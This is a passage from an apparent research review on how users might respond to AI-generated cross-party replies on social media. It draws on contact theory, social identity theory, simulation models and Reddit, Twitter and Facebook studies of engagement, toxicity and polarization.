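SIDE also has a strategic component, which concerns how people act in front of an audience. Other Democrats who recognise Dana's username can see whether she defends the party or concedes a point, which gives her a reason to show loyalty. She has no such audience in a private chat with a "Republican" chatbot. SIDE therefore gives more reason to expect hardening after a public reply than after synthetic contact, even if the words are identical.

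### How people can agree more and still divide

In the explanations so far, loyalties harden because someone feels threatened. Petter Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) proposes a way for society to divide without that threat. Its argument rests on a computer model in which each simulated person has a fixed party and a set of randomly chosen traits, which could stand for anything from views on taxes to a favourite team.

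At each step, one person copies a trait from a contact. People are more likely to copy contacts who already resemble them, and sharing a party counts as a resemblance, but they can also copy members of the other party. Nobody adopts the opposite of an opponent's view, so each interaction makes two people more alike.

Walsh (2022), in *Science Corner*, reran the published code, changing only the share of distant contacts. The program scores sorting from 0, when the parties do not differ, to 1, when each party is uniform and completely unlike the other. Sorting was very low with only local contacts, but substantial when the program replaced half or all of them with randomly chosen people from anywhere.

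When people's contacts are local, each place develops its own mix of traits. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of Republicans in Mississippi, who may resemble their Democratic neighbours more than they resemble Republicans in Texas. When contacts are distant, people can find others who resemble them in many ways and copy the few traits that still differ. Small chance differences between the parties then grow, because people mostly copy members of their own party.

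A model like this can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but not whether the mechanism is at work in the United States or how strong it is. Törnberg told Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, that science cannot conclusively answer whether social media causes polarization, because we cannot observe the same society without it.

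The results also depend on the models' assumptions. In the model in *Preventing extreme polarization of political attitudes*, people move away from views that differ too much from their own, but Törnberg's simulated people never do. Survey data support part of Törnberg's account. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* estimates that the sorting of political attitudes by party can explain 53–63% of the rise in affective polarization since 1980, while demographic sorting explains at most 2.5%.

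The model is less discouraging for AI replies than its conclusion suggests. It replaces people's local contacts with both distant allies and distant opponents. A Republican reply to Dana adds only an opponent, and if she copied a trait from it, the parties would become slightly more alike. The model also doesn't include posting or leaving, so it makes no prediction about engagement. It does suggest that a bot voicing the standard national Republican position could do less good than one that argued like a Republican from Dana's own town.

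An earlier model by Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, treats contact theory and the minimal-group findings as opposing forces. A person's identity grows stronger through contact with people who share it and weaker through contact with people who don't. People choose their online contacts for similarity but cannot choose their neighbours. As chosen contacts become easier to find, society can tip from weak identities and mixed ties to strong identities and uniform groups, and making such contacts harder to find again does not readily reverse the change. If this is right, cross-party replies would do less to weaken party loyalties in an already divided society than they might have before it divided.

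### Simulations with language-model users

Törnberg's later simulations replace simple rules with language models that play the users. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to play 500 people based on respondents to a national election survey. When the feed showed only posts from accounts that users followed, about 5% of partisan comments crossed party lines. When it showed popular posts from anyone, the figure rose to 15%, and the average toxicity score rose from 0.09 to 0.13, partly because users responded to posts that upset them. With a "bridging" feed, which favoured posts that the other party had liked, about two thirds of partisan comments crossed party lines and toxicity fell to 0.07.

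*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024) found a similar trade-off in a simulation based on the MeToo debate, where showing users opposing opinions weakened echo chambers but could increase toxicity. These results fit the view that the kind of message matters more than the amount of exposure.

A later simulation, in Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), had less hopeful results. The researchers let 500 simulated users post, repost and follow one another, and only about 8% of the follower ties between partisans crossed party lines. Showing users more posts from the other party barely changed that share, although the researchers had deliberately made the intervention stronger than a real platform plausibly could.

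But the users in this kind of simulation may have been partisan mainly because of their instructions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) used the same framework and similar user descriptions, which included the party each user supported and the politicians and groups they loved or hated. With full descriptions, the gap between users' ratings of the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey answers the descriptions were based on, and almost no cross-party ties formed.

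The team then removed the lines about love and hate and about party, but kept each user's ideology and main concerns. Cross-party ties rose toward the 21.5% that other researchers had found among US legislators on Twitter, although the simulated Democrats came close only when the team also removed how they had voted. The feed in the main results boosted posts from the other party, so Larooij and Törnberg's discouraging result for such feeds may be due in large part to how they described their users.

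Michailidis and colleagues suggest salience as an explanation. A language model treats every line of its description as an instruction, so a simulated Democrat always acts as a Democrat, while Dana forgets about party when she reads recipes. The trimmed descriptions are not validated either, since no version matched all the real-world benchmarks. Other simulations may err in the opposite direction. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated users often drift toward consensus when they run on models trained to be helpful and harmless. These simulations are useful for finding designs to test on people, but they are poor evidence of what Dana would do after a reply.

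### The salience dilemma

Dana has to see the person she liked as a typical Republican for her goodwill to extend to other Republicans. In a 1984 experiment by David Wilder, students who met a pleasant member of a rival college thought better of the college only if she seemed typical of it. But reminding Dana that she is talking to a typical Republican is also the first step toward making her feel threatened and defensive. Psychologists have proposed three solutions to this problem.

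Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in 1984 that contact should make group membership matter less. People should learn enough about one another to respond to each other as individuals, and if they do this often enough, the category becomes less useful to them. A Republican who talked about a daughter's struggles at school would be following this advice. The risk is that Dana treats that Republican as an exception.

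Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown replied in 1986 that group membership should stay visible during pleasant, cooperative contact, with each group contributing something the other values. Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven and colleagues found support for this in a 1996 study of Dutch pupils who worked with a Turkish partner. Pupils whose experimenter drew attention to the partner's ethnicity had a better opinion of Turks in general than the other pupils did, although they liked the partner no more. But Stefania Paolini and colleagues found in 2010 that unpleasant encounters make people more aware of group membership. A visible party label could therefore help goodwill from a pleasant exchange extend to the whole party, but it could also make an unpleasant exchange more damaging.

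Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed having members of both groups think of themselves as one larger group, such as parents with children in public schools. In a 1989 experiment, they and their colleagues brought together two groups of three. Encouraging the six people to see themselves as one group reduced bias mainly by raising their opinion of the former outsiders, while encouraging them to see themselves as separate individuals reduced it mainly by lowering their opinion of their former group-mates. If the same happened on a platform, Gaertner and Dovidio's approach would be more likely to raise Dana's out-party engagement, and Brewer and Miller's would be more likely to lower her in-party engagement.

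Groups can also fight over a shared identity. Wenzel et al. describe how groups tend to see their own characteristics as typical of the larger group, which makes the other side look like a poor example of it. If a bot appeals to Dana "as an American", she may reply that Republicans are the ones betraying American values. A narrower identity, such as parents at the same school, is probably harder to dispute in this way.

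Thomas Pettigrew suggested in 1998 that the approaches could work in sequence, with people first getting to know each other as individuals, then noticing their groups, and eventually seeing themselves as one group. A single public reply is too brief for this sequence. Brewer and Miller's approach looks safest for such a reply but is the least likely to bring Dana into Republican communities. Hewstone and Brown's approach offers more if the exchange goes well, but a platform cannot count on that when the reply is an argument.

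### What each theory predicts

There is some experimental evidence of hardening. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* includes a Twitter experiment in which opposing views increased polarization, but also a Facebook experiment in which opposing news reduced dislike of the other side. Both results concern attitudes. Tajfel and Turner, like Allport, made no predictions about engagement, so the engagement predictions in the table follow from adding the steps described above.

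The table compares a cross-party AI reply with an AI reply from the user's own side. It also separates threatening replies from harmless ones, since social identity theory does not predict that every meeting with an opponent will harden loyalties. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to measure how committed users were to their party beforehand and whether they felt threatened. Otherwise, supporters could explain any result by saying afterwards that the threat was present or absent.

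| Theory and situation | Out-party engagement | In-party engagement | Total engagement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact theory, after a good exchange | Rises | Steady or slightly lower | Steady or higher | Users enjoy the exchange but post no more in the other party's communities |
| Social identity theory, threat to a committed partisan | Friendly activity falls; hostile replies may rise | Rises | Steady or higher | Committed users feel threatened but post no more among their own side |
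| Social identity theory, threat to a weakly committed partisan | Falls | Falls | Steady or lower | Weakly committed users rally to their party as much as committed ones |
| Social identity theory, no threat or party not salient | Little change | Little change | Little change | Users turn to their own side as much as they do after a threatening reply |
| SIDE, threat in an anonymous public thread with party salient | Friendly activity falls further | Rises further | No clear prediction | Users harden no more than when they know one another as individuals |

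## What users do after a cross-party reply: evidence from platform records

Xia and colleagues come closest to testing the table's predictions on a real platform. They followed people who commented in r/news, Reddit's largest community for US news, and checked where those people posted after a supporter of the other party replied to them. Democrats and Republicans both use r/news, so it resembles the general forum where Dana wrote about public schools. The team removed known automated accounts, so the results describe replies from people and apply to AI replies only by analogy.

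### How the study compared users

The team gathered every comment posted in r/news in August and September of each year from 2014 to 2018. For each user, they looked at the 30 days before and the 30 days after the first reply the user received in that period. If nobody replied to the user, they used the user's first comment instead.

Users who received no reply are the baseline, because people often comment on the news during a busy spell on Reddit, and their activity would rise and fall around the date of the comment anyway. Activity also peaked among these unanswered users, but the rise in out-party activity lasted much longer among users who had received a reply.

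Reddit accounts do not list a party, so the team inferred it from where people posted. They identified 87 political communities and used scores from earlier research that run from −2 (extremely left-wing) to 2 (extremely right-wing). A user's leaning is the average score of the political communities they comment in, weighted by how much they comment in each. Suppose Dana made three quarters of her political comments in r/politics, which scores −1, and a quarter in r/Conservative, which scores 2. Her leaning is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25, and the team counted anyone below zero as a Democrat.

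The scores reflect who uses a community rather than what people discuss there, so r/guns and r/Christianity count as extremely right-wing and r/atheism counts as left-wing. If Dana asks r/Christianity about a baptism, the study records the question as out-party engagement.

The team dropped users with no clear leaning and replies unrelated to politics or society, which left 92,642 cases over the five years. The first reply came from the other party in 23,469 cases and from the user's own party in 25,739. There was no reply in the remaining 43,434.

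The researchers also distinguished top-level comments, which respond to the news story, from nested comments, which respond to another user. Someone who writes a nested comment is already talking to people, perhaps to opponents, and may be more willing than most to hear from the other side.

### A small rise after almost any reply

The team used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a user would post more in the other party's communities after the reply. They adjusted for users' leaning and earlier activity. Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so raising *e* to the coefficient gives the odds ratio. For a cross-party reply to a nested comment, the coefficient was 0.177, which gives an odds ratio of 1.19. Users who received such a reply therefore had 19% higher odds of posting more in those communities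 than users who received no reply.

The last column illustrates the odds ratios using an invented baseline in which 20% of users who got no reply posted more in the other party's communities.

| First reply received | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Share posting more, if 20% did with no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party, to a top-level comment | 0.080 (not significant) | 1.08 | 21.3% |
| Cross-party, to a nested comment | 0.177 | 1.19 | 23.0% |
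| Same-party, to a top-level comment | 0.189 | 1.21 | 23.2% |
| Same-party, to a nested comment | 0.262 | 1.30 | 24.5% |

These differences are all small. Surprisingly, replies from a user's own party were associated with larger increases than replies from the other party. If hearing from a Republican drew Democrats into Republican communities, replies from fellow Democrats should have been associated with smaller increases.

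In all five years, users who got a reply to a nested comment were also more likely to post more in their own party's communities, whichever side the reply came from. For replies to top-level comments, the rise was significant in all five years when the reply came from the same party and in four of the five when it came from the other party. The rise was not significantly larger after cross-party replies than after same-party replies. It should have been if cross-party replies were driving people back to their own side.

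The out-party results for top-level comments varied more from year to year. The association was significant for cross-party replies only in 2016, an election year, and for same-party replies only in 2017 and 2018. Over the five years, users who received a cross-party reply fell further behind those who received an average reply, mainly because the rise after same-party replies got bigger rather than because of a growing backfire.

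Users' own politics mattered more than who replied to them. Left-leaning users' odds of increasing their out-party activity were about half those of right-leaning users. Users who posted mostly in the most partisan communities had odds about 21% lower than other users. Some of the difference between left and right may come from the scoring. Because r/politics, Reddit's largest political community, counts as left-leaning, a Republican who argues there is recorded as visiting the other side, while Democrats have no right-leaning community of that size to visit.

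The reply's length, sentiment and toxicity, and whether it contained a link, did not help predict what users did next. Adding them made the model worse once the team allowed for the extra variables. This is slightly discouraging for anyone who expects an AI system's politeness to make the difference. But the test pooled replies from both parties, so it doesn't show whether politeness matters more when the reply comes from an opponent.

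### The case for feedback-boosted engagement

Xia and colleagues conclude that cross-party replies did not clearly depolarize users or backfire. Compared with same-party replies, they should have led to more out-party activity if they depolarized users, and to less out-party activity or more in-party activity if they backfired. Neither pattern held consistently across the years, and the results were much the same for the out-party share of users' partisan comments. A simpler explanation is feedback-boosted engagement, meaning that people who get a reply post more, including in political communities.

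*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) describes a Facebook trial in which a 10% increase in likes and comments led people to create 0.7% more posts. Srinivasan also ran an experiment on Reddit in which bots added comments written by a language model to randomly chosen posts. Users whose posts received three extra comments wrote 15% more posts over the following week, but those who received six extra comments wrote no more than usual on average.

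The six-comment result seems to partly reflect the comments' quality. Other users were more likely to downvote those comments and to accuse the accounts of being bots. Srinivasan found that well-received comments increased posting and badly received ones reduced it. Reception wasn't randomized, so this part of the evidence is weaker. Still, other Democrats might downvote a Republican bot's reply as soon as it appears, and then Dana's posting might not increase as it usually would.

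Other studies have found a smaller increase in posting, or none. *Good Question!* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 6,700 of 22,856 people who had posted a question received positive feedback on it. Over 12 weeks they posted more answers, but the rise in posts of all kinds was significant in only one of three models. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied votes on 42 million comments on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They matched commenters who had written comments of similar quality, one received well and the other badly. Those whose comments were badly received went on to post more than the others, and their later comments were worse. Praise had no such effect on how much people wrote.

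These results are compatible because the feedback was different in each case. Srinivasan's users received replies under their posts, while the users Cheng and colleagues studied had their writing rated. A cross-party reply can work as either kind of feedback. Dana may take it as a sign that someone is interested in her views or as public disapproval, and both could lead her to post more.

Feedback may also affect whether people cross party lines again. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *From Attention to Dialogue*, studied US state legislators on Twitter in 2020 and 2021. Legislators whose cross-party posts drew an unusually large response mentioned the other side slightly more often in the following weeks (2.2% more for Republicans and 1.3% for Democrats). This evidence is only suggestive, because the study is observational and politicians have more reason than Dana to seek attention.

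### Weak points in the Reddit evidence

Self-selection most affects the comparison between users who got a reply and users who didn't. The regression adjusts for how much people posted in the previous month but not for how provocative they are, and provocative comments probably attract more replies. This is less of a problem when comparing users who got cross-party replies with users who got same-party replies, because everyone in both groups got a reply. The evidence against both depolarization and backfire comes from this second comparison, so it is stronger than the evidence that replies raise engagement.

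This still does not prove that the two kinds of reply have the same effect. If cross-party replies made some users more curious about the other side and others angrier with it, the changes could cancel out in the average. Social identity theory predicts something like this, since committed and weakly committed partisans should react differently to a threat. The study compares hyper-partisan users with others but does not report the effect of a cross-party reply separately for each group.

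Excluding comments voted below zero may hide polite but unwelcome visitors, and it could also hide a backfire. Suppose the Republican reply annoys Dana so much that she goes into r/Conservative and insults people there. The members vote her comments down, and the study records no out-party activity from her. If Cheng and colleagues are right that downvoted authors post more, the excluded comments could be a fast-growing part of users' later activity.

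Some communities also keep opponents out. Under its 2016 rules, r/The_Donald, then one of the largest communities of Trump supporters, was for Trump supporters only, and moderators would remove dissenters. A Democrat who had grown curious about Trump's supporters could read it but hardly take part. Low out-party activity therefore partly reflects who was allowed to post, and a study that counted reading might find more change.

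The study's "first reply" is also only the first in the two-month period. Many users had presumably argued with the other party before, and many would receive further replies in the next 30 days. The estimates therefore show what happened after one more reply to people who had probably already received several. An AI system could answer Dana every day, and Xia and colleagues point out that it might take several exchanges to change behaviour much. More contact could also put people off, as the youth camps in India suggest.

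Finally, the newest data are from 2018, when users had little reason to suspect that a fluent political reply came from a machine. Reddit's communities have also changed since then, and the difference between same-party and cross-party replies shifted even within the study's five years. A large effect from a single cross-party reply would probably have shown up despite these problems, but the study is a poor guide to whether a small effect is positive or negative.

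### How often opponents already answer each other

Cross-party replies are already common in the conversations an AI would join. In Xia and colleagues' r/news sample, 48% of first replies came from the other party. Right-leaning users were in the minority there, and 68% of the first replies they received came from opponents, compared with 37% for left-leaning users. So a Republican in a mostly Democratic forum has little need of an AI to see Democratic views.

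De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, found more cross-party replies than chance would produce. They identified supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by the campaign communities they posted in, then examined 716,765 exchanges among these supporters in r/politics during 2016. Half were between opposing camps, compared with the 45% expected if people had replied without regard to politics. Clinton supporters in particular replied to the other side, sending 72% of their replies to Trump supporters.

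On YouTube, conservatives were more likely than liberals to comment on the other side's videos. Wu and Resnick (2021), in *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube*, used comment text to estimate the politics of users who commented on US political videos between January and August 2020. Among those with at least ten comments, 82% of conservatives had commented on a left-leaning video at least once, and 62% of liberals had commented on a right-leaning one. The typical conservative made 22% of their comments on left-leaning videos, while the typical liberal made about 5% on right-leaning ones. This may be partly because the left-leaning channels include mainstream news outlets that people watch whatever their politics.

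In the 2020 Twitter sample that Çetinkaya and colleagues studied, Democrats and Republicans replied across party lines at nearly the same rate, 34% and 33% of their replies. The rate varied more by topic. It was highest in threads about politics, reaching 53% to 60% in discussions of impeachment and election strategy, and mostly between 23% and 30% in threads about music, books, food or religion. People therefore meet opponents most often where party is most salient, which is where social identity theory gives the most reason to worry.

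By the 2024 election, Republicans were writing most of the cross-party replies on X (formerly Twitter). *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) used a language model to label the politics of people who replied to political posts. Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, and Democrats wrote 29% of the replies to Republican posts. About half of all these replies crossed party lines, compared with a third in 2020. However, the 2024 data contain only posts with political keywords, so we can't conclude that cross-party replies have become more common.

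### Replies across party lines are ruder

Cross-party replies are ruder than same-party replies on all three platforms, though not always by much. Most of the studies measure rudeness with Perspective, a Google tool that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Wu and Resnick found that 15% to 18% of cross-party replies on YouTube were toxic, compared with 10% to 13% of same-party replies. The rudeness was mostly aimed at other users. People from the other side who commented on a video instead of answering someone were hardly more toxic than anyone else.

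Cross-party replies were also more toxic under videos that leaned toward the replier's own side. Liberals' replies to conservatives were toxic 18% of the time under left-leaning videos and 15% under right-leaning ones. Conservatives' replies to liberals were toxic 17% of the time under right-leaning videos and 15% under left-leaning ones. Dana would therefore get worse treatment from Republicans in a Republican community than elsewhere. If a courteous bot leads her to expect a friendly welcome there, the visit could undo the good impression the bot made.

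On X in 2024, cross-party replies were more toxic in both directions, but Singh and colleagues describe the differences as small. Democratic posts received more toxic replies overall mainly because so many Republicans answered them. In the 2020 Twitter data, Democrats were warm and supportive with one another and often accusatory or dismissive with Republicans, while Republicans wrote in much the same way to both sides.

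In r/politics, the difference came partly from Clinton supporters replying more positively to each other. On a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), their replies averaged 0.058 to fellow supporters and 0.011 to Trump supporters. Trump supporters' replies to one another averaged 0.013, only slightly more positive than the replies they got from Clinton supporters.

Crossing party lines can also bring out better arguments. According to *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019), Clinton supporters on Reddit were more likely than Trump supporters to switch to persuasive argument when they spoke to the other camp. In the Twitter study by Çetinkaya and colleagues, discussions of how schools were operating had a lot of cross-party contact and relatively little toxicity. Dana's subject may therefore be fairly well suited to a cross-party reply,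 at least when people are discussing a particular school rather than which party hates children.

An AI system could easily be more polite than the average opponent. But users who have learned to expect hostile replies from the other side may be suspicious of a polite one, and other people can still join the thread and be rude.

### Hostility toward the other party and sharing

Platforms also reward people for attacking the other side. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed posts by news outlets and members of Congress on Facebook and Twitter. People shared posts about the other party about twice as often as posts about the author's own party. Mentioning the other party predicted sharing much better than emotional language did.

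Researchers have since found similar patterns in other countries. During the 2025 German election, TikTok videos that expressed hostility to another group had 57% more shares and 79% more comments, according to *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) estimates that politicians' posts attacking other parties received about 3.2 times as many likes and 1.7 times as many retweets as posts praising their own party. These are correlations, and attacks may cluster around big news that would have drawn attention anyway.

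The pattern has exceptions. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* studied partisan accounts in July 2024, after the attempt to assassinate Trump and after Joe Biden ended his campaign. Hostility to the other party was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both Democrats and Republicans, but immediately after the threat to each party's leader, expressions of solidarity within that party became much more predictive. This fits social identity theory's idea that people rally to a threatened group, although the opposing party was not clearly to blame in either case.

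*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) points out that large studies usually treat all negativity toward opponents as one thing. They therefore cannot tell whether people are sharing harsh criticism or claims that the other side has no right to take part in politics. There is good evidence that posts attacking the other party draw more engagement than posts praising one's own. It is less clear which kinds of attack have this effect, or how much of it comes from the attack itself.

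Politicians gain engagement less consistently from direct cross-party replies than from attacks in general. Biswas and Lin found that Republican legislators got less engagement when they replied to or mentioned the other side, while Democrats got slightly more. Rude cross-party replies got Republicans 18% more engagement, but rude mentions reduced engagement for both parties. An AI system that learned to maximize engagement could become ruder in its replies for the same gain, so whoever runs it would have to give it a different goal.

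The best evidence on how audiences respond comes from an experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026). Donati and Song ran Facebook posts for a racial justice organisation, reaching about a million users, and randomly varied the two comments beneath them. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised readers' reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. Real users wrote the comments, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what an opponent would say.

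The increase was largest in conservative areas, where many readers presumably agreed with the critics. A Republican bot that answers Dana in public may therefore mainly energise Republicans who are reading along. In a companion survey experiment, opposing comments made Democrats angrier and less curious than they made Republicans, and cut donations to the organisation by 7%. A platform that judged the bot by thread activity could consider it a success even if Dana never posted again.

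### Whether users take part less

Xia and colleagues' study was not designed to detect users leaving. Its measure of whether users posted more does not distinguish someone who left Reddit from someone who carried on as before. When the team calculated the out-party share of partisan comments, they had to exclude the roughly 26% of users who made no qualifying partisan comments in the 30 days after. The models do not test whether these users were more likely to have received a cross-party reply, so a group the size of Sam's type could be among them.

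Users may be more likely to leave when they are ignored than when someone disagrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that users who received no feedback were the most likely to leave a news community. People who get no replies may have been less interested, or written less interesting comments, to begin with, but the result gives some reason to think that an argument with a Republican would be no more likely to drive Dana away than being ignored.

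The case for expecting people to withdraw comes from a 2002 study by the political scientist Diana Mutz, based on US surveys. Mutz found that people whose friends and acquaintances held mixed political views were less likely to vote and take part in politics. She argued that hearing both sides can leave people ambivalent, which gives them less reason to act, and that people with friends on both sides also avoid politics because any stand they take will upset somebody.

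The second reason hardly applies to a stranger's reply on Reddit, let alone a bot's, since Dana has no friendship to protect. But the first could still apply. If the bot persuades her that school choice has some merit, she may feel less sure of herself and post less about schools. Contact theorists would call that exchange a success, even though it would look like a failure if judged by the number of comments.

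Some later evidence is consistent with Mutz's. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis of Facebook data that linked political disagreement among friends to lower turnout. De Francisci Morales and colleagues found a small correlation between cross-party exchanges on Reddit and voter abstention. Because that correlation is based on where users lived, it can't show that the users who argued with opponents were the ones who didn't vote.

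But when Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants in 2019, they found practically no relationship on average between exposure to opposing views and political participation. The type of exposure, the type of participation and the study method did not explain the result. Biswas and Lin cite several studies in which disagreement increased participation. Mutz may therefore be right about some people while others react the opposite way, and it would be a mistake to assume that cross-party replies generally reduce participation.

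A more recent study, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), suggests who might withdraw and who might post more. In it, 520 Americans joined private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Those who saw the discussions as toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing, but among people who did post, those with the same perceptions tended to post more. The researchers did not randomly assign these perceptions, so heavy posters may have found the discussions toxic because they had spent so much time in them. If the perceptions do affect participation, a hostile thread could lead one person to stop posting and another to post more, and the average number of comments would not show either change.

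## Field experiments that changed what users see

Random assignment removes the self-selection that weakens the Reddit evidence. Researchers have mostly used it to change which posts appear in people's feeds, leaving them free to respond or scroll past. These experiments show how people react when they see more of the other side's posts, but not what Dana would do after a Republican answered her.

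### Adding the other side to the feed

The best-known evidence of backfire comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, then offered some of them, chosen at random, money to follow a bot for a month. The bot shared messages from politicians, organisations and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, while Democrats who followed the conservative bot showed no detectable change in their views.

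The backfire was in policy opinions measured by a survey, so we don't know whether those Republicans went on to post more among Republicans. Because participants were paid, we also can't tell whether any would have followed the bot otherwise, or kept following it once the money stopped. And the messages came from political leaders, who often write to rally their own supporters. People might have responded better to an ordinary Republican writing about a local school.

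The economist Ro'ee Levy published a Facebook experiment in 2021 with a more hopeful result. Levy randomly offered users subscriptions to the pages of liberal or conservative news outlets, and many people accepted outlets from the other side. Two months later, those who had seen opposing news were slightly less hostile to the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put the fall in affective polarization at 0.03 SD, or just under one point on the feeling thermometer. Policy opinions did not detectably change.

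The subscriptions also changed which news sites Levy's participants visited, so some of the new exposure continued outside Facebook. But Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show participants posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both.

The two results are compatible, because Bail and colleagues measured opinions and Levy found an improvement in feelings. Saveski, Gillani and colleagues (2021), in *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media*, suggest that how people encountered the opposing views may matter too. They also describe a third experiment, in which researchers paid people to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage and to subscribe to related Facebook pages. This had no significant effect on feelings toward the parties, but it lowered trust in mainstream media for up to a year.

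### Removing posts from the user's own side

In 2020, a team of academics and Meta researchers took the opposite approach and removed like-minded material (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). They first measured what American users normally saw. The median user got about 50% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

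The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran for three months around the presidential election. For a random half of them, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower, including nonpolitical posts. Like-minded sources' share of their feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, while the other side's share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. More than half of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning.

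The change had no measurable effect on affective polarization or on the other seven main attitudes. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. An effect as small as Levy's would be at the edge of what the team could rule out. The result may be weak partly because little of the feed was about politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. Much of the material added from people who vote the other way was therefore probably nonpolitical, such as holiday photos and recipes.

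Time on Facebook did not change significantly either, but people did change how they treated the posts they saw. To see how, suppose that Dana used to see 143 posts a day from like-minded sources and reacted to 10 of them, or 7.0%. Now she sees 92 and reacts to 7, or 7.6%. Her in-party engagement has fallen, but she is more likely to react to any given post from her own side. (The numbers of posts are the experiment's averages, and the reactions are invented.)

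The real results followed this pattern, and the pattern for posts from the other side was the reverse.

| Effect of the changed feed (SD) | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and reactions, total | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Comments and reshares, total | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Clicks and reactions, per post seen | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Comments and reshares, per post seen | +0.13 | −0.02 |

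Nyhan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out congenial material. That fits social identity theory, but the ranking itself could also produce the pattern. When Facebook pushes like-minded posts down, the ones that stay near the top are probably those it already expected the user to care about most, such as news of a sister's engagement. The opposing posts that move up are ones it had ranked lower. Even a user who took no notice of politics would then comment more often on the remaining like-minded posts and less often on the opposing ones.

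Either way, out-party engagement rose by less than the extra exposure would suggest. A platform can increase cross-party activity just by showing more cross-party posts, but each post will probably get a smaller response.

### Two Twitter trials with weaker results than their summaries suggest

Lira Luttges and colleagues cite two trials as evidence that showing people the other side can fail or backfire. In one, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that replaced a user's Twitter feed with a stranger's. Each time the user pressed a button, the extension picked one of 200 real accounts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and rebuilt the feed its owner would have seen. Saveski and colleagues were therefore comparing strangers' feeds from the user's own side with strangers' feeds from the other side.

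The 1,611 participants spent 29% longer in opposing feeds than in like-minded ones and were 37% more likely to click on, like, retweet or reply to something there. Both differences are small in absolute terms. The extra time was 27 seconds, which implies that people spent about two minutes in an opposing feed and a minute and a half in a like-minded one. The team suggests that novelty made the opposing feeds more interesting. If so, the effect might wear off in someone who saw such a feed every day.

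After scrolling through 50 tweets, some participants rated whether they could understand why people might hold the views in the feed. Ratings were 11 points lower on a 100-point scale for opposing feeds. This difference does not show that anybody's understanding fell, because Democrats find it easier to understand why people hold Democratic views whatever feed they see. To find out whether seeing a Republican's feed helped or harmed their understanding, the team would have needed to ask Democrats who had not just seen one whether they could understand why people hold Republican views.

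Participants were also 16 points more interested in talking to the owner of an opposing feed than to the owner of a like-minded one. This offers some support for contact theory, but these people had chosen to install a tool for seeing the other side, and 91% of them leaned left. The researchers also invited 1,600 Twitter users, but only 1.4% of them used the tool. Most participants probably came because of press coverage.

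Before people saw their first new feed, the extension asked half of them to think of a disagreement with a friend if they came across something they disagreed with. Among those who then saw opposing feeds, the request raised the understanding rating by about 8 points and did not significantly change engagement. This comparison is fair because both groups were rating opposing views.

The claim that recommending opposing accounts makes people less willing to talk comes from the other trial, *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (Gillani, Yuan and colleagues, 2018). It had users look for themselves on an online map of politically active Twitter accounts. Some users saw a grey map, some saw one coloured by political leaning, and some saw the coloured map with recommendations of up to five accounts to follow that would make their network more diverse.

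People who got recommendations became 0.18 points less interested, on a five-point scale, in talking to someone with different politics, compared with people who saw the grey map. But only 53 people answered both surveys, the *p*-value was 0.08, and the overall model for that question was not significant. The result could easily be chance, particularly as the study also tested three other survey questions, so it is weak evidence against AI replies.

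Its evidence on behaviour is equally thin. Seven of the 35 people who got recommendations followed at least one suggested account. A week later, the recommendation group had slightly more diverse networks than the grey-map group, but the difference had disappeared by the second week. None of the three groups differed significantly from 81 users whom the team never contacted, and the tool had no detectable effect on the political slant of the links people shared.

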